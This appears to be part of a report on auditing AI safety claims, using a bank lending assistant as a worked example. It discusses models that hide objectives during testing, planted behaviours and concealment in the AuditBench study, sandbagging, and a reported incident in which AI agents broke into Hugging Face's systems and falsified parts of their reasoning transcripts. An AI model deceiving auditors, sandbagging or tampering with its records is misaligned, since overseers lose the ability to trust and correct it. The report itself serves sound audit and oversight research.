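*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a broader argument against relying on outputs. It calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, "The approval gap is under 1 point on these 8,000 pairs" isn't fragile if another auditor can run the same pairs, but "The assistant has no hidden preference" is fragile if the only evidence is that nobody saw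 one.

Their central argument concerns a model that has a dangerous property but hides it whenever somebody tests it. Such a model leaves the same test record as a model that never had the property, so the record can't distinguish them. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

odds after testing = odds before × (chance of a clean record with the property / chance of a clean record without it)

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has some hidden objective. If the model would hide it perfectly, every test would come back clean whether or not the objective exists, so the suspicion is still 10% after a million clean tests. If the objective would show in 1% of tests, 500 clean tests reduce the suspicion to less than 0.1%. If it would show in only 1 test in 10,000, the same 500 tests reduce the suspicion only to 9.6%.

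The argument is therefore decisive if a model always hides its objective, but weaker if the model sometimes reveals it. Nobody knows how often a model reveals an objective they haven't found. Some models already recognise many of their tests, so an auditor can't assume that it happens often.

Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are often adequate for bounded claims, such as a limit on demographic bias, and for showing that a model has some capability. They consider such tests insufficient for claims of absence, such as "the model has no hidden objective" or "the model does not deceive". Both vendors' claims about effects are bounded, but a brochure statement that Vendor B's model "no longer registers ethnicity" is a claim of absence and needs evidence from the activations.

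They also compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators can get, and concluded that all of them require something evaluators can't verify. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to avoiding this because it mostly tests bounded claims. The ratings are less exact than they look, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary text and applied their rule inconsistently. The rule compares the access needed for the evidence a law accepts with the access evaluators have. California's SB-53, a transparency law for advanced AI, accepts developers' own tests and documents, which evaluators can often see. It still gets the worst rating, because Seth and Sankarapu think such evidence can't settle claims about catastrophic risk. They may well be right, but better access to the same kind of evidence wouldn't fix that.

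### A pilot for internal evidence

To find out whether internal evidence can do better, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot with six parts:

1. The developer makes a claim that test inputs can settle, in the form "the model reliably does X in context C". Their example is refusing detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. Along with refusal rates, the developer supplies a probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, a patching result that identifies components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.
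3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds in advance. The probe needs an AUC of at least 0.95 on new scenarios involving concealment, the ablation needs an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations on the refusal rate, and the before-and-after difference has to be positive. The developer and verifier may agree on stricter thresholds but not looser ones.
4. The verifier reproduces each result inside a secure enclave, so the weights stay sealed.
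5. Both sides fix the computing budget beforehand, for example one day on an Nvidia H100 chip.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the results.

The sixth rule may be the most valuable, because a developer that can hide failures can keep trying until something passes. Independent minimums also make sense when the developer is paying the verifier.

The thresholds need work. A probe could pass the pilot and still be a poor monitor when deception is rare. The probe threshold draws on experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. They flagged 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a model's 100,000 replies were deceptive, such a probe would flag about 97 of them and about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

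The ablation threshold is ambiguous because its size depends on which variation the standard deviation measures. If the refusal rate varies by 2 points between repeated runs and by 20 points between topics, the required effect could be 3 points or 30. The before-and-after threshold is too weak because random error alone would produce a positive difference about half the time. The pilot also doesn't require comparisons with random directions or components. An auditor using it for Vendor A should add them, and should compare the model with the edit on and off because there was no training to compare before and after.

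A more basic problem is that the pilot tests bounded claims, although it was proposed because behavioural tests can't support claims of absence. Test inputs can largely settle a claim like "the model reliably refuses". To train a probe for a hidden objective, the verifier would need examples of a model pursuing that objective, which nobody has if the objective is unknown. Passing the pilot could strengthen a claim about refusals, but it wouldn't show that a model has no hidden objective.

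Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments can already run in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They think full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights is still beyond what current enclaves can handle, and that comparisons with the original model would require developers to share weights they consider commercially sensitive.

### Whether internal evidence is just as fragile

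Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. A verifier might reproduce a probe that detects information the model doesn't use, or a developer might train a model so that its internals pass the tests.

Seth and Sankarapu reply that the pilot requires three kinds of evidence, and that agreement among them is harder to fake than any one result. This helps only if the three can fail separately. Suppose every harmful prompt in the examples mentions chemistry and none of the harmless ones does. The probe may learn to detect chemistry, the patching result may identify components that process chemistry, and safety training on the same prompts may have strengthened both. The three results would then agree, but all of them could be wrong about harmfulness. They accept that the design might fail, and say that governments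 should then ask developers for narrower claims instead of standardising weak evidence.

A clean result from probing a model's internals is ambiguous too, because the probe would find nothing whether the model had no hidden objective or had one the probe couldn't read. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability tools to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

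How much a clean result from a tool that inspects a model's internals should reduce suspicion depends on how often the tool would catch a model that had the property in question. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has the property. If a probe would catch 80% of such models and wrongly flag 5% of others, a clean result reduces the suspicion to about 2%. If the probe would catch only 10% of them, with the same rate of false positives, the suspicion falls only to about 9.5%. Internal evidence can therefore be much better than a record of clean outputs, but only if somebody has measured the tool's catch rate on models that resemble the one under audit. Researchers try to measure that rate by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it.

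### Searching for planted behaviours

In an early experiment of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team that was denied access to the data. That supports deeper access in general, but it doesn't isolate the value of seeing activations, because the teams also differed in their access to data. And with only four teams, a single failure would fall on the restricted team one time in four even if access made no difference.

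*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale with AI auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly. The combinations produced 56 models.

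The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, then made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
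| Making the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped with the easiest group, the models trained on documents without the direct penalty for confessing. Five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on that group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for the best black-box tool. On models trained with the penalty, the white-box tools made the agent's success rate slightly lower than with chat alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average.

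Some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. When the agent audited a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

In other cases internal evidence clearly helped. Chat alone identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and adding the autoencoder raised this to 8. A tool that describes activations in words identified it in 14 runs, but black-box tools with help identified it in 15.

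These results count against the idea that an auditor with more access always finds more. They are weaker evidence about verifying a named intervention. The agent had to search for an unknown behaviour, but Vendor A's auditor already knows what the direction is supposed to represent and needs the activations to confirm it. That auditor may also have the old model for comparison, which *AuditBench* didn't provide as a tool. All 56 models were narrowly fine-tuned versions of one model, and a stronger agent might use the internal evidence better.

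All 56 models also had a planted behaviour to find, and the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses. An auditor who makes 10 accusations about every model will sometimes be right, but will also accuse a harmless model 10 times. The benchmark therefore measures how often the agent finds a planted behaviour, not whether a failed search is a good reason to clear a model.

"Black-box" access can also mean more than customers normally get. The best tool removes the chat format entirely, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An auditor negotiating for black-box access should ask for control over the raw input as well as permission to send messages.

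Auditors sometimes need more than a model's outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. This fits Seth and Sankarapu's argument, because sandbagging hides a capability from the tester.

### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

An auditor with internal evidence also has to use it properly in a report. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested this with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. An AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote a report on each passage under ten conditions that differed only in the extra evidence it received, producing 600 reports. Some of this evidence consisted of notes about the passage, and some described the activations of a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage.

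Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. For misuse of evidence, a lower score is better.

| Evidence | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

In the fourth condition, a control, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without telling it. The auditor cited this irrelevant evidence almost as often as the right evidence, 9.65 times per report compared with 10.13. In 39 of the 60 control reports, the auditor reached largely correct conclusions but severely misused the evidence. It warned that the evidence was weak in only three of those 39.

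A bank could easily receive a report that reaches the right conclusion about its lending assistant because the auditor ran good tests on matched pairs. The same report might include pages of feature labels that another model wrote and that support nothing. A reader who saw the right conclusion and 10 citations would probably trust the labels too.

The experiment is a poor guide to how useful internal evidence is in general. The passage already contained the answer, so the auditor didn't need to know how Gemma processed it. Reports based on notes alone also had no internal evidence to misuse, which partly explains their perfect misuse score. The package with both kinds of evidence contained about 23 items and the notes alone about three, so the package's small advantage in usefulness may come from its size. Both models were small by 2026 standards, and a better auditor might have noticed the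 mismatch.

The control is still worth copying. Before relying on a reviewer, human or AI, the audit firm can replace the activations with ones from an unrelated model and see whether the reviewer's conclusions or stated confidence change. If the reviewer explains Vendor A's edit just as confidently from the wrong activations, the firm should disregard the explanation based on the correct ones.

### What outside evaluators receive

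Developers have mostly provided access suited to behavioural tests. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model. Companies have sometimes allowed more than plain queries, such as fine-tuning a model or seeing the probabilities of its output tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. These findings rest on public information, so evaluators may have had more access under private arrangements.

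Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier versions and versions without safety training | Minimal, with more detail on safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and token probabilities | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including safety training data | More than 20 business days |

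The 20-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which 20 days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls short even of AL1. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 without much risk. AL2 would cover nearly everything for Vendor B except the presence claim, but an auditor would need AL3 to fully test Vendor A's mechanism claim.

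The main argument against deeper access is that it could help somebody steal or copy a model. Even token probabilities can reveal details of its design. Casper and colleagues suggest several precautions, including having auditors develop their tests on a mock model before the tests are run on the real one. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

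*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls on-site work the preferred arrangement but not yet feasible. Such work has since started on a small scale with Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that on-site evaluators test specific claims about a developer's monitoring systems, such as the presence claim that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models.

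Auditors can work on site and still lack access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied mainly on roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with the agents' message board. They couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators therefore depended on records that the agents had been able to alter, and had no activations to check them against.

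Such comparisons may become more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

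Anthropic's team has used its tools to investigate why models misbehaved. Lindsey adds that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An outside auditor, who usually has less time and access than Anthropic's researchers, should therefore be cautious when such a tool finds no problems.

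An auditor who gets only a week with the lending assistant should first ask for the version without the intervention, because the intervention's effect can't be measured without that comparison. Token probabilities should come next because they save time. If the assistant would approve an application 60% of the time, estimating that rate from its answers with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 runs, but one query that returns the probabilities gives the rate directly. Vendor A's activations should come third, because only the vendor's presence and mechanism claims depend on them.

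## Writing the audit opinion

The auditor has to write an opinion that the bank's managers can rely on without having seen the tests. Financial auditors already have rules for this, and most of them apply to AI. Two standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board are especially useful. ISA 500 covers evidence in audits of financial statements, and ISAE 3000 covers assurance on most other subjects, which could include a claim about a model.

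### Evidence, criteria and assurance

Both standards require "sufficient appropriate evidence", which means there must be enough evidence and it must be relevant and reliable. Meeting one requirement doesn't make up for failing the other. The bank's 8,000 pairs are plenty for measuring the approval gap, but even 8 million wouldn't show what Vendor A's direction represents. ISA 500 also treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as generally more reliable than second-hand evidence, which is a good reason to rerun some applications instead of trusting the vendor's log.

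The auditor also needs suitable criteria, which under ISAE 3000 are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them to the same facts would reach similar answers. "The gap is within 1 point" meets that test, but "the assistant is fair" does not. Incomplete criteria are harder to spot. For example, an assistant could have met the original pass marks for selectivity by referring every applicant.

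ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the edit ran on the bank's live applications." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and writes something like "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the edit did not run." US accountants call the two kinds of work an examination and a review.

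A limited-assurance report has to summarise what the auditor did, because a hurried reader could find the two sentences equally reassuring. If the auditor checked only 20 applications and found no problem, the edit could still be failing on up to 14% of all applications. Neither level of assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage, so "reasonable assurance" doesn't mean 95% confidence.

When something is wrong, the auditor modifies the opinion. The form depends on whether the statement is false or the evidence is missing, and on how far the problem spreads:

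| Problem | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified opinion ("except for ...") | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer (no opinion) |

If Vendor A refused to share its activations, the auditor would disclaim an opinion on the mechanism claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason. It cites ISA 705, the standard on modified opinions, but under that standard a refusal leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. An unexplained refusal is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show the claim is false.

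### AI assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by researchers at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), adapts these ideas to companies that build the most advanced models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Unlike the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, AALs also cover how long the auditors work and how much of the company they examine. The costs are loose estimates, and the last column gives the outlook in January 2026.

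| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, token probabilities, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
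| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, weights, training data, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them, and some professions wouldn't call the result an audit. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they could still miss a hidden training run. Only AAL-4 is designed to catch a company that is determined to deceive its auditors. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

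These levels fit the lending assistant poorly. Testing Vendor A's mechanism claim requires white-box access, which first appears at AAL-3, but testing one direction in one model doesn't require several years inside a company. The auditor should instead state the assurance for each claim separately, such as reasonable assurance for presence and limited assurance for selectivity.

A more useful idea for the bank is that an opinion should lapse when its assumptions stop being true. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and deployment it covers, and the changes that require a new review. If the bank installed a new version of the underlying model in March, an opinion from January would no longer apply.

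### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

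In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). During internal use, it tests the models' alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment. A safety case would have to explain why those safeguards make the risk acceptable.

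The main claim of Vendor A's safety case might be that the approval gap is under 1 point, with the test results as evidence. The case would also have to state the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, Vendor A might argue that because its direction separates applicants by ethnicity, neutralising that direction removes information about ethnicity. Once the vendor has written that step down, an auditor can see that it doesn't follow, because other directions may carry the same information.

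Developers write their own safety cases, so a safety case is a statement to audit rather than an audit opinion. They write it to reach a favourable conclusion and may not look hard for contrary evidence. Under AVERI's proposal, auditors at AAL-2 would verify most or all of a company's safety case.

### What the White House accord requires

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

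The board committee could give an outside auditor some of the influence that bank supervisors expect an effective challenge to have. But the auditor is asked only whether a control works, which means checking whether it is present and what effect it has. A company could therefore meet the commitment without anyone testing why the control works.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to these, as Stan reports:

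| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

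The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor who starts in early January may have no agreed criteria to apply, and the later standards will be the company's own. ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to use criteria that a company wrote, but the auditor has to decide whether they are suitable and make sure readers can see them.

### Who may audit, and who pays

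In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules for auditors, which he argues would protect careful firms from being undercut.

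Both executives work for firms that sell such services, and rules about who may audit would probably help established firms. That doesn't make their criticism wrong. Mascellino's summary of the two-page accord doesn't mention any such definitions either.

California's cybersecurity audit rule shows that independence isn't hard to define. According to the copy of the rule on myctrl.tools, the auditor can be internal or external, but must be free from the business's influence and must not help develop procedures or prepare documents that they may later assess. An auditor who had helped Vendor A choose its steering strength would fail that test.

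*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more detailed safeguards. A lead auditor would hold no shares in the company, staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and the fee wouldn't depend on the result. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor may soften a report in the hope of being hired again. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. That threshold may be too strict for frontier AI, which has few possible clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Several of the proposal's co-authors also work for groups that assess AI developers, including Apollo Research and METR.

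There is a reasonable case for keeping the commitments voluntary. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents the layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path to self-regulation and calls the framework "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves questions open.

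Voluntary commitments can change quickly, which helps while the tests are unsettled. If a 2017 law had required saliency maps, developers might have had to keep producing explanations that researchers discredited a year later. Some companies are already writing their own rules for assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first on-site assessors, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

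This argument is much stronger for test methods than for independence. The companies can require auditors to disclose who pays them without first understanding neural networks better. They could do so before 31 December by adopting AEF-1, an existing standard that requires AI evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

### The completed audit file

The lending assistant's file uses the invented results from the earlier worked examples, including several in which a vendor failed. It assumes that both vendors' versions treated all 50 Polish pairs alike.

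| Claim | Vendor | Evidence | Wording the auditor can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A | All 1,000 logged applications pass | "In our opinion, the edit ran on the bank's live applications. With 95% confidence, it failed to run on at most about 3 in 1,000." |
| Presence | B | The weights on 11 servers match those tested; the weights on one do not | "The claim is incorrect. One of the bank's 12 servers held different weights from those we tested." |
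| Effect | A | Differing pairs fall from 60 to 15 out of 500 (3%; interval 1.8% to 4.9%); gap of 0.4 points, with no interval | "The edit reduced the number of differing pairs from 60 to 15. We could not confirm that the true rate is within 3% or the gap within 1 point." |
| Effect | B | Differing pairs fall from 60 to 10 out of 500 (2%; interval 1.1% to 3.6%); no result for the gap or for a model trained on neutral examples | "The number of differing pairs was 60 before training and 10 after it. We could not confirm that the model meets either limit, or that the corrective examples caused the fall." |
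| Mechanism | A | A new probe on the edited activations predicts ethnicity with 85% accuracy | "The claim is incorrect. The edited activations still contain information that predicts ethnicity." |
| Mechanism | B | No claim to test | "Vendor B makes no claim about the model's internals, and we give no opinion on them." |
| Selectivity | A | Share of defaulters approved up 0.8 points and age gap up 0.4, with no intervals; other tests incomplete | "We give no opinion on side effects. The two increases we measured were within their limits, but we did not complete the other tests." |
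| Selectivity | B | Referrals of borrowers who had repaid rise from 2,000 to 2,300 out of 10,000 | "The claim is incorrect. These referrals rose by 3 percentage points, and the limit is 1." |
| Durability | A and B | No quarterly results yet; no differences in 50 Polish pairs | "We give no opinion on durability. Our findings cover only the versions we tested. On Polish applications, the rate of differing pairs could be as high as about 6%." |

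Only the presence claim for Vendor A gets a clean opinion. Both effect claims get qualified opinions, and the three claims marked "incorrect" get adverse ones. A single grade for each vendor would hide that both interventions greatly reduced the number of differing pairs on the test.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Loading the right weights onto the last server might be enough to fix Vendor B's. The auditor could also run the rest of the bank's 8,000 pairs. If Vendor B's share of differing pairs stayed at 2%, the interval would end at about 2.3% and the model would meet that limit. If Vendor A's share stayed at exactly 3%, it would need a better edit rather than more pairs, because the top of the interval would always be above 3%.

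Vendor A could also narrow its mechanism claim from "the edit removes information about ethnicity" to "the edit neutralises one direction that differs between ethnic groups". The narrower claim is less impressive, but the 85% probe result doesn't contradict it. The auditor would still need to compare that direction with a neighbourhood direction before calling it "the ethnicity direction".

Vendor B's increase in referrals is harder to dismiss. Even if the auditor treats the borrowers before and after training as two separate samples, the entire 95% interval for the increase, about 1.9 to 4.1 points, is above the limit.

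### Correcting an overstatement

Suppose a draft of the report contains this sentence:

> Vendor A removed ethnicity from the lending assistant, so ethnicity no longer affects its recommendations.

The probe contradicts "removed", and 15 pairs still received different recommendations. Some of those differences may be random variation between runs, but the auditor hasn't shown that all of them are. The word "so" also presents the edit's supposed mechanism as the reason for the result. The evidence supports this instead:

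> Among 500 matched pairs, Vendor A's edit reduced the number of pairs that received different recommendations from 60 to 15. The true rate of different recommendations may still exceed the 3% limit, and the edited activations still contain information that predicts ethnicity.

The corrected version is longer, and a vendor is unlikely to put it in a brochure. The auditor can't stop a vendor from quoting only the first half, but the contract can require the vendor to publish the whole opinion alongside any quotation.

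### What another auditor needs to repeat the work

Under AVERI's proposal, a report would state its scope and exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair. The full report would contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. For the lending assistant, that means:

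- hashes of the weights, vector, midpoint, configuration and code, with the dates of testing
- the prompt, the serving software and its version, and any settings that control randomness
- the pass marks and scoring rule, with proof that the auditor fixed them before seeing results
- the code that creates matched pairs, and a hash of the pairs the auditor used
- raw counts for every test, including failed and abandoned ones, and the numbers of repaired and spoiled pairs
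- the method for training each probe, and every control direction
- any access the vendor refused, and the vendor's response to the findings
- who paid the auditor, and any other ties between them

The auditor shouldn't publish the pairs themselves, because a vendor could train on them. A second auditor can receive them in confidence and use the published hash to check that nobody has changed them. The first auditor can also hide a unique string in the test files. If a later model can complete that string, its developer probably trained it on those files.

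The report should also say how closely a repeat audit should match the first. A second auditor who tests the same 500 pairs should find the same 15 differences, apart from variation between runs. With 500 new pairs, chance alone could move the count by about 10 in either direction, so a result of 22 wouldn't contradict the first audit, but 40 would.
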